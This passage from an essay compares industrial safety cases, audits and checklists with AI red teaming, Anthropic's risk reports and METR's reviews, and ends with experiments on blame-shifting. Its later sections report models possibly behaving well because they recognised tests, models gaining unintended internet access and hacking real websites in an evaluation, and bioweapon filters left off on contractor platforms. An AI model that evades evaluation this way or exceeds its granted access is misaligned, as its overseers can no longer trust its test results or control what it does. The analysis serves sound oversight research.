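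Pakistani prosecutors treated the fire as arson linked to extortion. In 2020 an anti-terrorism court sentenced two members of the MQM, a political party, to death and four of the factory's gatekeepers to life in prison. The owners received no sentence, which the Clean Clothes Campaign criticized in *Verdict Ali Enterprise factory fire ignores systemic safety failures*. A higher court set aside the gatekeepers' life terms in 2023. Dawn's *SC acquits 2 MQM workers in Baldia factory fire case* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court gave the two men on death row the benefit of the doubt and acquitted them on 10 June 2026, which left none of the six convictions in place.

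Their lawyer had argued that three of the factory's gates were locked, allegedly on the owner's orders, and that iron grilles on the windows trapped the workers. He had an obvious reason to direct attention to the owners. But if he was right about the exits, the owners would deserve blame for many of the deaths even if someone else started the fire.

The companies further from the factory largely escaped legal responsibility. Four people from the victims' association sued KiK in Dortmund in 2015, but the court dismissed the case in 2019 because the time limit for the claims under Pakistani law had passed. KiK had separately agreed to pay about $5 million towards compensation. RINA rejected a request from 180 families for compensation. Italian prosecutors opened a criminal investigation, but an attempt to hold RINA accountable in an Italian court had failed by 2020, according to the Business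 & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pakistan*.

Three days after the acquittals, relatives carrying framed photographs of the dead went to the Karachi Press Club. They wanted to know whom they should hold responsible, according to Dawn's *After SC verdict, families of Baldia factory fire victims seek answers* (2026).

### The dam that engineers declared stable

On 25 January 2019 a dam holding back mining waste collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil. The mud buried the mine's offices and canteen and killed 270 people. The mining company Vale owned the dam, and the Brazilian branch of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, had declared it stable in September 2018.

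The engineers had measured how close the dam was to failing. A dam's factor of safety is its strength divided by the load on it, so a dam with a factor below 1 should fail. TÜV SÜD calculated a factor of 1.09 for the kind of sudden collapse that later happened, which meant the dam was only 9 per cent stronger than it needed to be. Specialists had recommended at least 1.3. The equivalent in AI testing would be finding a serious flaw, reporting the measurement accurately and still declaring the system safe.

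One of the engineers later told police that he felt pressure from Vale to sign. If so, he was in a difficult position, but he had a duty to the people below the dam and could have refused. Vale also bears responsibility, since it had access to the calculation and had put its canteen in the path of the mud.

In January 2020, state prosecutors charged 16 people with homicide, 11 of them from Vale and five from TÜV SÜD, and charged both companies with environmental crimes. The case later moved to the federal courts. In March 2024 an appeals court ended the prosecution of Fabio Schvartsman, Vale's chief executive at the time of the collapse, for lack of evidence, and prosecutors appealed. In 2021 Vale agreed to pay 37.7 billion reais, then about $7 billion, in a settlement with the state of Minas Gerais and other authorities. The town of Brumadinho and relatives of one of the dead sued TÜV SÜD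 in Munich. TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility.

Prosecutors in Brazil charged people from both the company that owned the dam and the company that certified it. In Karachi, the only people convicted were the alleged arsonists and the men at the gates.

### Eighteen audits in New York

New York City has tried to make employers audit the software that helps them choose whom to hire. Under Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, an employer must have an independent auditor check such software for bias every year and must post a summary of the results. The auditor divides the rate at which the software selects people from each group by the highest rate for any group. If it picks 50 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.6.

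The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can post the 0.6 and keep using the software, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audits and 13 of the notices that should tell applicants about the software. The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and the law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer that posted no audit is exempt or ignoring the law.

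City officials did little better. The New York State Comptroller's office reported in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) that the city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The office's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had received only two complaints about hiring software in two years, perhaps because rejected applicants rarely know that software rejected them.

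*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026 by the digital rights group CDT, warns that badly designed outside assessment of AI could protect companies more than people. It cites New York's law as one that seems too narrow to have meaningfully changed what employers do. The law has so far produced less comfort than Power might have predicted, because there have been so few audits.

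### Sixteen companies and thirty indicators

AI developers have also promised to do red teaming. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined a year later. The first commitment was to have people inside and outside the company red-team its models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and harm to society.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 76 per cent of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company met 53 per cent of the indicators. OpenAI met 25 and Apple met four.

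Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for red teaming every area of risk named in the commitment. Google and Inflection were the only companies to get credit for empowering their trust and safety teams, which meant building safety assessments into the process before launch and letting the teams act against malicious users. OpenAI had the highest overall score but did not get that point.

Some of the points were easy to earn. All 16 companies got one for joining an information-sharing forum, because they belonged to the same government consortium. But only seven got the point for joining a forum that shared information about risks. Companies also automatically passed the indicators on labelling AI-generated audio and images if they made neither.

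The researchers used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish proof. A company may therefore have scored low because it did the work without publishing evidence of it, and a high score may partly reflect good publicity. In Power's terms, the study is itself an audit of records, and the researchers are open about this. They recommend that future commitments specify what would count as evidence that they were kept, and that companies publish a report on what they did, for example after six months.

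### When a checklist saves lives

Surgery offers some of the best evidence against the view that checklists do more for companies' reputations than for anyone's safety. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items and requires the team to pause before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. The team confirms the patient's identity, for instance, and counts the sponges and instruments.

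In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009), Haynes, Weiser and colleagues compared surgical outcomes at eight hospitals in eight countries before and after the hospitals adopted a checklist, with nearly 4,000 patients in each period. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the rate of major complications from 11 to 7 per cent. The study had no control group, so other changes at the hospitals may have contributed.

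Ontario later told all its hospitals to use surgical checklists and to report publicly how often they did. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) covers 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 operations. The hospitals reported almost perfect compliance, but the death rate fell only from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, which could easily have been chance, and the complication rate barely changed. One explanation is that many teams ticked the boxes without pausing to talk. Another is that Ontario's hospitals were already safer than some in the first study and had less to gain.

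Intensive care units in Michigan had more success with a short checklist for using large-vein catheters, a common cause of blood infections. Staff had to wash their hands, clean the skin with a particular disinfectant, cover the patient fully, avoid the groin where possible and remove catheters that were no longer needed. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) reported that infections fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use within 18 months. This study had no control group either, but the fall was large and lasting.

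Each item on the Michigan programme's checklist addressed a known cause of infection. Hospitals also counted infections and regularly reported the results to the units, so a unit that ticked every box but whose patients kept getting infections would find out. Except in an emergency, staff were to stop a doctor who skipped a step.

Pilots' checklists work under similar conditions, since the items are specific and a pilot can see at once whether the flaps are in the right position. They still fail when crews don't use them. In 1987 the crew of Northwest Airlines Flight 255 skipped the taxi checklist in Detroit and took off without extending the flaps. The crash killed 156 people.

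Parts of red teaming could meet these conditions. The item "A Portuguese-speaking pharmacist has tested the medical answers" is specific, and anyone can check it. A list could also require that testers examine the final version of the model and that an executive reply in writing to every severe finding. Forgetting any of these steps would be a plain mistake, and a list is an easy way to prevent it. An executive's signature beside an unfinished item would also make it easier to assign blame.

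"The model is safe" is a poor checklist item because nobody can confirm it by looking. Developers have no measure as clear as Michigan's infection counts. A chatbot's maker may never hear about the woman who took ibuprofen with her warfarin, because she and her doctor may not connect the bleeding with the chatbot. Until developers look for such cases, they can complete their checklists without learning whether fewer people are getting hurt. Most testers also lack the authority of a Michigan nurse, who could stop the procedure when a doctor skipped a step.

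## Safety cases and who must make the argument

Staff can complete a checklist without explaining why its items make a product safe. A safety case gives that explanation in writing so that other people can challenge it. According to the podcast The Safety of Work, the organisation usually describes its system, lists the hazards and the controls for each one, and then argues that the remaining risk is tolerable.

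### A small safety case for a chatbot

Suppose the developer of the medical chatbot wrote a safety case before releasing it. A very short one might look like this.

| Part | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | The chatbot is acceptably safe for adults who ask about common medicines. |
| Context | This applies to version 4, in English, on our own website, with a filter that blocks dangerous drug advice. "Acceptably safe" means at most one dangerous answer in 10,000 conversations. |
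| Argument | Dangerous answers are rare in ordinary use. Customers are unlikely to provoke one by wording a question oddly. We will hear about any that still occur and correct them quickly. |
| Evidence | A red team of pharmacists found four ways to get dangerous advice in three weeks. Engineers fixed all four, and the team could not make them work again. Pharmacists then read 30,000 randomly chosen trial conversations and found no dangerous answers. In a drill, staff corrected a planted error within a day. |
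| Assumptions | We will release the version we tested. The filter is on for every user. The pharmacists can recognise a dangerous answer. Later customers will resemble the people in the trial. |

The red team's result supports the second step of the argument, about oddly worded questions. It shows only that skilled people found four flaws in three weeks and that those four attacks no longer work. To conclude that customers are unlikely to find a fifth flaw by accident, the developer also has to argue that three weeks was long enough and that the pharmacists tried the kinds of wording customers use. The pharmacists can describe what they tried, but the developer chose the three-week period and has to defend it.

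The evidence that dangerous answers are rare in ordinary use comes from the 30,000 trial conversations, which by the 3/n rule put the failure rate below one in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence. The red team's result can't show this, because the pharmacists weren't asking ordinary questions. The red team also can't establish that a rate of one in 10,000 is acceptable. At that rate, a million conversations would produce 100 dangerous answers, and somebody at the developer has decided that the chatbot's benefits justify them.

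If the woman taking warfarin is hurt, an investigator can compare what happened with each row of the table. If she asked in Portuguese, the developer had no argument for letting her use the chatbot. If the filter was off, one of the assumptions was false, and the investigator can ask who was supposed to check it. If one of the four old attacks still worked, either the engineers or the red team reported something untrue. A press release mentioning independent experts wouldn't help the investigator do this.

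Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. In his speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), the judge Charles Haddon-Cave described diagrams yards long and warned of "a false comfort in complexity".

### The operator has to argue

On 6 July 1988 the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded and burned in the North Sea, killing 167 people. A public inquiry under the Scottish judge Lord Cullen concluded that the first leak probably began when the night shift started a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. At the time of the disaster, operators mainly had to follow detailed rules, and government inspectors checked whether they did. In his 1990 report, Cullen recommended that each operator write a safety case for its own installation. Regulations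 made this compulsory in 1992.

The operator became what British safety law calls a duty holder, the named person or organisation that keeps formal responsibility for a risk. The operator may pay consultants to calculate how a fire would spread, or even to draft the whole document, but it still has the duty to have a sound case. The regulator must accept the case before the installation may operate, but acceptance doesn't relieve the operator of that duty.

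Under this arrangement, the operator also carries the burden of argument. A regulator who doubts the safety case doesn't have to prove that the platform is dangerous, because the operator has to show that it has controlled the risks.

A legal duty to write a safety case doesn't guarantee that anyone thinks hard about it. When Cullen later investigated the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999, which killed 31 people, a senior railway inspector told him that it was "completely ineffective" for train companies to have outside consultants produce their safety cases. Another witness complained that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was any good. The Ministry of Defence made the same mistakes despite these warnings.

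### The aircraft that was "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a very hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't get to and that had no automatic fire suppression.

The government appointed Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, to investigate. His terms of reference, reproduced in *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, included "to assess where responsibility lies". His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), traced the danger to design changes made in about 1969, 1979 and 1989, but he considered the aircraft's safety case the best opportunity to discover it.

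The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team was in charge of that safety case, which was developed between 2001 and 2005. The team hired BAE Systems, the successor to the companies that had designed and modified the aircraft, to do the first two phases, and did the third itself. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

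Haddon-Cave found that BAE had rushed, leaving 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire hazard from the hot pipe, was both "Open" and "Unclassified". At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left unresolved.

The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the work without proper supervision. It signed off BAE's reports without reading them carefully, and when it dealt with the remaining hazards itself, it classed H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports. The engineers and crews at RAF Kinloss, where the aircraft were based, might have noticed what was wrong, but hardly any of them knew the safety case existed.

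The Nimrod had flown successfully for 30 years, so the people involved assumed it was "safe anyway" and treated the safety case as paperwork. Haddon-Cave thought this assumption had fatally undermined the whole process. Thirty years of flying was good evidence that the aircraft didn't often catch fire, but much weaker evidence about the risk from a rare combination of leaking fuel and a hot pipe, especially as the aircraft grew older and the RAF used it more heavily. In November 2004 a hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave said should have been a "wake up call".

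The project team had one fairly good excuse, since BAE had misled it, but the unresolved hazards were in reports the team could have read. Haddon-Cave wrote that the team had "outsourced its thinking". He held that BAE and the project team each bore substantial responsibility, that neither one's failings excused the other, and that QinetiQ bore a share too.

Haddon-Cave also blamed individuals, unlike the 11 September commission that Thompson criticised. He criticised ten people: three from BAE, including its chief airworthiness engineer, three from the project team, two from QinetiQ, and two successive Chiefs of Defence Logistics, who had presided over cuts and reorganisations that distracted people from airworthiness. SKYbrary's *Nimrod Review* quotes him as saying he named people only where it was "necessary, fair, proportionate and in the public interest". According to News Sniffer's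 *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict*, he also blamed BAE's leaders for its culture.

Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces to keep safety cases but stop outsourcing them. He proposed calling them "Risk Cases", to remind people to manage risk rather than assume safety, and giving the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major part in writing them. He also recommended an independent airworthiness authority. The Ministry of Defence first responded by creating the post of Defence Chief Airworthiness Engineer, and in 2010 it set up the Military Aviation Authority. The Authority's rules make named commanders at three levels, from the air station up to the head of the service, the duty holders for the lives their aircraft put at risk. A commander who can't justify a risk has to reduce it, stop the flying or take the matter to the next level.

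The safety case had left a gap in responsibility between three organisations, and the reform filled it by making an individual responsible. An AI developer can leave the same gap if its managers assume that outside evaluators would have objected to anything serious, while the evaluators assume that the managers have read the findings.

### Whether arguing for safety makes people see it

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) describes Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, as probably the best-known critic of safety cases. She argues in papers including *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016) that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may overlook or explain away signs that it isn't.

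The bias can also spread to the regulator. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), an email discussion among safety engineers, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's worry that regulators who read a persuasive case adopt its writers' mindset when they should act as adversaries. Haddon-Cave had seen a similar problem in the armed forces, where safety cases argued that equipment was safe without examining why it might be unsafe. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that it is "extremely difficult, or even impossible" to write a safety case without this bias.

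In reply to Rae, Peter Ladkin asked why, if confirmation bias was such a big problem, the engineers who assess civil aircraft didn't suffer badly from it. In a related message, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, an engineer pointed out that some companies present the same case for the same equipment both to civil aviation authorities and to regulators who require safety cases. He saw no systematic difference in the assessments. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases as resting on false premises, such as the belief that engineers write them only at the end of a project, but they accept that the risk of confirmation bias deserves serious consideration.

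These replies rest largely on the experience of a few engineers. They make it doubtful that safety cases are worse than other ways of certifying equipment, but they don't show that the bias is harmless. A more practical reply is to give someone the job of attacking the argument. Tim Kelly of the University of York, whom Haddon-Cave cites, says that building a safety case and challenging it take different skills, and that the skills to challenge it are often missing. QinetiQ was supposed to check the Nimrod safety case and didn't.

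A red team could be the challenger for an AI model, but only if the developer lets it criticise the safety argument as well as attack the model. In the chatbot example, the developer lists the four repaired flaws as evidence of safety. A red team with that freedom might reply that finding four flaws in three weeks suggests there are more, or ask who has checked that the filter is always on.

### From proposals to risk reports

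In 2024 several groups of researchers proposed that AI developers should write safety cases too. Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four ways to argue that a model won't cause a catastrophe: it isn't capable enough, the controls around it would stop it, it can be trusted not to cause one, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first argument was the easiest to make in 2024 and has become harder with each new generation of models.

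Anthropic tried out the format the following year. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that the company's models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of sabotage, meaning harmful autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. They called the report practice for future obligations and published it with two reviews, one internal and one by METR. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that the argument covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and was also meant to cover future models within stated limits. Offshore safety cases similarly define the context in which they apply.

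Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, went further by assessing the company's activities as a whole, including models it used only internally. It covered four dangers: sabotage by AI, automated research, and two kinds of chemical or biological weapons. On sabotage, Anthropic cited its experience with earlier models and its tests for dangerous goals. It then argued that the models couldn't fool those tests and had limited ability to plan anything complicated without writing the plan down.

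Red teaming was supporting evidence. The filters that block help with weapons were one of the main safeguards, and Anthropic relied on bug bounties and other red teaming to assess how hard the filters were to get past. The company rated the risk from three of the dangers as very low and the risk from the fourth, new kinds of chemical or biological weapons, as low "but with substantial uncertainty".

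Anthropic also wrote that its continued work on AI passed "a societal cost-benefit test". One can disagree with that judgment, but it is clearly Anthropic's and not a tester's. In this respect, a risk report shows who is responsible more clearly than most system cards do.

### A survey of sixteen people

METR reviewed two of Anthropic's arguments in 2026. In March it agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from misbehaviour by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis. METR worried that the model had behaved well in tests because it recognised that it was being tested, and knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed.

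METR was more critical in May, when it reviewed the February report's section on automated research. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was far from able to replace its researchers. The model had already reached the top of most tests that might have measured this, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the survey. The most important question was whether the model could do the job of an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. An employee who thought the chance was 40 per cent and one who thought it was zero would have ticked the same box. Even if all 16 had ticked it, the survey couldn't have shown that the risk was very low.

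Five employees did not tick it at first. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of them had never directly answered the question. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the employees hard, though it received only summaries of the conversations. The survey's introduction described the survey as one of the company's main inputs for ruling the danger in or out, and one table covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

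This is close to what Leveson feared, and it did not require anyone to lie. Anthropic asked follow-up questions only about the answers that suggested more risk, so any mistakes it corrected were likely to be overestimates of risk. It would not have followed up with an employee who had underestimated the model.

METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. But it accepted the conclusion because its own tests suggested that the model couldn't automate research, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model doing so.

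Relying on months of uneventful use sounds a little like assuming that the Nimrod was safe anyway. Such use is fairly good evidence about automated research, because a model that could replace whole teams of scientists would be hard to overlook. It is weaker evidence about sabotage, which a model might hide or attempt only rarely. METR's March review also cited weeks of public use without a major incident, and METR admitted that it would have been less confident without that evidence.

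Anthropic made an inadequate argument, and METR found better evidence for the same conclusion. METR's reasoning was honest and probably correct, but Anthropic still had not done its part of the work. If every reviewer made up for weak arguments this way, developers would have less reason to make sound ones.

### The filter that was off

In August 2026 Anthropic published a second risk report, with an unusually clear example of a false assumption. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), from May 2025 to April 2026 the bioweapon filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rated and tested Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the blocking also switched off the logging, so nobody was reviewing what the filters would have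 caught.

The red teaming behind the February report, however good it was, showed how hard the filters were to defeat, which is of no use where the filters aren't running. Anthropic admitted that in February it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It also wrote that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its contractors. A red-teaming job would have been enough to give that person unfiltered access.

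When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had a Claude model search the conversations. The model marked 1,197 as high risk, but 757 of these came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red teaming. Staff read the 62, along with a sample of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thought the gap was very unlikely to have increased the danger to the public. Even so, it changed its rating for February from "very low" to "low", partly because it now thought similar problems were more likely to exist elsewhere.

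This episode is a point in favour of risk reports. Because Anthropic had published an argument in February, it could say exactly which part had been wrong. The blogger thezvi was at first sceptical of the reports but now welcomes them, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), because they disclose alarming facts that the company could have kept to itself.

But thezvi doubts some of the arguments in the new report, including the assurance that Anthropic's monitoring would notice a model misbehaving badly. In one of the company's own evaluations, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only in a later review, prompted by trouble at OpenAI. He also objects to how the report uses its list of eight ways a model might cause a catastrophe. Dealing with the dangers on a list is weak evidence about dangers left off it, as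 the contractor platforms had been.

### Who can reject the argument

Anthropic's risk reports make the developer responsible for the safety argument, which is better than leaving readers to draw their own conclusions from test scores. Whether the developer remains responsible depends on what happens when its argument is poor.

Under Anthropic's policy of July 2026, a developer "should make a strong argument" that its models won't cause various catastrophes. Anthropic presents this as a recommendation for the whole industry and says it can't commit to following it alone. Its own executives decide whether its risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic must get an outside review only if a model passes the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report omits important information. The company's oversight trust can also request a review, but had not requested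 one for the August report. Anthropic had a Claude model criticise the draft. The model took 24 minutes, and one of its criticisms was that a section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticism fair but still published the report.

Under the policy, an outsider will also check roughly once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. The check will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it will have much the same limitation as the railway audits that a witness criticised after Ladbroke Grove.

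A developer that judges its own argument can also change what it has to prove. Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, but it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In August the company reported that its models might provide significant help but didn't meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the narrower wording, and the change was public. An offshore operator, by contrast, couldn't redefine acceptable fire risk by itself and then report that its platform met the definition.

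METR could say openly that it was reviewing the report, but Anthropic could veto publication of the review. Anthropic didn't veto it or remove anything, and METR wants future agreements to let the company redact reviews but not block them. METR published one review of the report as it stood and another that took account of the corrections it expected, so readers could see what Anthropic had got wrong.

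Sometimes METR writes the argument itself. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of the danger from AI agents working inside four developers. METR has since proposed that developers work with it to produce and share evidence about such dangers. METR takes no payment for its assessments, and its argument may well be more careful than one by a company with a product to sell. But a developer could then cite METR's conclusion instead of giving its own reasons. It would be safer for the developer to publish its case first and for METR to look for flaws in it.

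Anthropic itself says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are adequate. In the offshore industry, a regulator could reject a safety case if it found the evidence inadequate, and the operator would have to improve the case before starting production. When METR published its criticism in May, Claude Opus 4.6 had been available to the public for about three months.

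## Whether sharing a task lowers blame and care

If a chatbot hurts someone, most people will learn about it from a short news story rather than a risk report, and the story may mention that outside experts had tested the chatbot. The testing may change how much people blame the developer, even if it doesn't change how much blame the developer deserves. Economists and psychologists have studied this with small games and invented stories in which one party causes harm through another.

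### Handing over an unfair choice

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put students in Zurich into groups of four to share 20 points, each worth about $2.40. One student, called the dictator, could give everyone five points, or give nine points each to himself and a second student and one point each to the other two. He could also hand the decision to the second student, who then had to choose between the same two splits and would gain just as much from the unfair one.

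One of the two receivers, the students who might lose out, could then spend a point to take away up to seven points from the others, in any combination. The receivers decided in advance how they would punish the others in every possible situation.

When the dictator chose the unfair split himself, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from him and 0.75 from the second student. When he handed over the choice and the second student chose the unfair split, receivers took 1.31 points from the dictator and 3.96 from the second student. The dictator's punishment fell by 69 per cent, even though his gain and the receivers' losses were the same in both cases.

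Dictators who delegated still got some of the blame. Receivers took more from them than from a second student who had no say, perhaps because the dictators could have guaranteed a fair split and didn't.

Dictators seem to have anticipated this. Only 17 per cent delegated when nobody could punish them, but 56 per cent did when receivers could. Delegating was also their most profitable choice, earning an expected 5.93 points after punishment, against 4.80 for being fair and 4.73 for being openly unfair. In a version with ten rounds, the share of dictators who delegated rose from 53 per cent in the first five rounds to 66 per cent in the last five. Receivers had the same ten rounds to see through the tactic, but they didn't start punishing it more.

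Delegation changed who was punished for an unfair split, but it hardly changed how often the receivers got one. When punishment was possible, 38 per cent of groups ended up with the unfair split if the dictator had to decide himself, and 39 per cent if he could delegate.

The design may exaggerate the shift because receivers could take away at most seven points in total, whereas blame may have no such limit. A receiver who took all seven from the second student could take none from the dictator. Many receivers wanted to use all seven, since 29 of 71 took the full amount from a dictator who was openly unfair.

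### A formula for dividing blame

Bartling and Fischbacher also proposed a formula for how people divide responsibility for a bad outcome. It gives each person a share according to how much their action raised the probability of the outcome.

Suppose the receivers at first expect a 30 per cent chance of an unfair split. The dictator delegates the choice to the second student, whom the receivers trust slightly less, so the chance rises to 40 per cent. The second student then chooses the unfair split, which raises it to 100 per cent. Of the total rise of 70 percentage points, the dictator caused 10 and the second student 60, so the dictator is one-seventh responsible and the second student six-sevenths.

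This formula explained 42 per cent of the variation in punishment, compared with 21 per cent for a measure based only on the outcome and 29 per cent for one based on how unkind each person's intentions were.

Applied to red teaming, the formula assigns no responsibility to a tester who finds a dangerous flaw and reports it, because the report doesn't make harm more likely. A tester who falsely calls the chatbot safe may get a large share if the developer would otherwise have delayed the launch. But if the developer would have launched anyway, the formula assigns the dishonest tester no responsibility, because the false report made no difference. The formula also makes the shares add up to one, the assumption Zimmerman rejected. Although it describes fairly well how students punished each other, it is a poor guide to whom they should have punished.

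### When the other party has little power

The second student in Zurich could have chosen the fair split, but a tester usually can't stop a release. Experiments whose intermediaries have less power are therefore more relevant.

In a doctoral thesis, Oexl reports a similar game with $20 and four players. The dictator could split the money fairly, choose an unfair split, or pass the decision to an intermediary, who could only choose which of the two recipients got $2 and which got nothing. Recipients took $2.58 from a dictator who chose an unfair split directly and $1.92 from one who delegated. They took $0.95 from the intermediary when the dictator chose the unfair split and $1.72 when the dictator delegated, although the intermediary couldn't have given them a fair share.

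In another version, the intermediary could only press a button that made a computer pick one of the unfair splits at random. Delegation then hardly affected the intermediary's punishment, which rose from $1.06 to $1.20. The dictator's punishment still fell, but the evidence for this is weaker, and this version had only 32 recipients.

Coffman (2011), in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, removed the intermediary's power in a different way. One player had the right to split $10 with a poorer player and could sell that right to a third. A buyer who paid $10 had to keep the full $10 to break even, which left nothing to decide. A fourth player could then reduce the first player's earnings. The average reduction was $5.22 when the first player kept the $10 and $4.30 when the first player sold the right for $10, although the poorer player got nothing in either case.

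The fourth player could punish only the first player, so the reduction in punishment can't have come from punishing the intermediary instead.

| Experiment | What the other party could do | Punishment for acting directly | Punishment for acting through the other party | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartling and Fischbacher | Choose a fair or unfair split | 4.27 points | 1.31 points | 69% |
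| Oexl, choice version | Choose which recipient lost more | $2.58 | $1.92 | 26% |
| Oexl, button version | Start a random draw | $2.17 | $1.64 | 24% |
| Coffman, price of $10 | Nothing | $5.22 | $4.30 | 18% |

The less the other party could do, the less the first player gained by involving them, but even a powerless intermediary helped. The experiments had different rules and participants, so their exact percentages aren't comparable. In one of Coffman's variants, which was about taking money rather than keeping it, using a third party made no clear difference.

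Leaving a decision to chance can also reduce blame. In another version of the Zurich game, the dictator could leave the decision to a computerised die with a 40 per cent chance of producing the unfair split. Receivers took 2.98 points from the dictator when the die produced that split, compared with 4.64 when the dictator chose it. A developer might similarly be blamed less if it lets automated red teaming determine whether a model passes.

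### Advice from someone with a reason to please

In all these games, the first player gives something up, at least formally, whereas a developer that hires a red team keeps the decision and receives information. The closest match to this arrangement is therefore *Moral Perceptions of Advised Actions*, an experimental paper about decision makers who get advice and then choose for themselves.

Advice to be selfish substantially reduced the punishment for being selfish, even though everyone knew that the advisers had an incentive to tell the decision makers what they wanted to hear. This may be partly because the advice made the selfish choice look more necessary, but follow-up experiments showed that this wasn't the whole explanation.

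A testing firm that wants another contract and delivers a clean report is in much the same position as these advisers. If the result also applies to testing firms, the report will still protect the developer from blame even when readers are told that the developer paid the firm. Disclosure is still worthwhile because it helps people who examine the evidence closely, but it shouldn't be the only safeguard.

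The result doesn't apply to a tester who reports a severe flaw but can't stop the release, because that tester has given the opposite advice. People would probably punish a developer more harshly for ignoring a warning, provided they hear about it.

Oexl's experiment is more informative about the blame that such a tester might receive. A tester with no real choices resembles the intermediary with the button, who received little extra punishment. But testers make choices, such as how severe to call a flaw. Oexl's recipients punished an intermediary for a choice that couldn't have given them a fair share, so people might also blame a tester for rating a flaw "moderate" even if the developer would have ignored a rating of "severe".

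Having someone else deliver bad news can also backfire. In *Shifting blame?*, Garofalo and Rott had a spokesperson announce unfair decisions made by someone else. When there was room for shifting blame, recipients punished both the spokesperson and the decision maker more often and more heavily than when the decision maker announced the decision. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to the way spokespersons delivered the message. If a developer's first statement after an injury comes from its testers, the public might therefore be angrier with both.

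### Stories about companies

*Dirty Work, Clean Hands* (Paharia, Kassam and colleagues, 2009) bases one of its stories on the drug company Merck, which sold two cancer drugs to a smaller firm. The smaller firm raised the price, and some patients' monthly costs went from $160 to $1,100.

In the invented version, some participants read that a large company had raised the price of a cancer drug from $3 to $9 a pill. Others read that it had sold the drug to a smaller company, which raised the price to $15. On a scale where 10 meant very unethical, participants rated the large company 6.85 for raising the price itself and 5.05 for selling the drug, even though the sale was worse for patients. Other participants, who read both stories, judged the sale more unethical. Stories about toxic waste and air pollution produced the same reversal.

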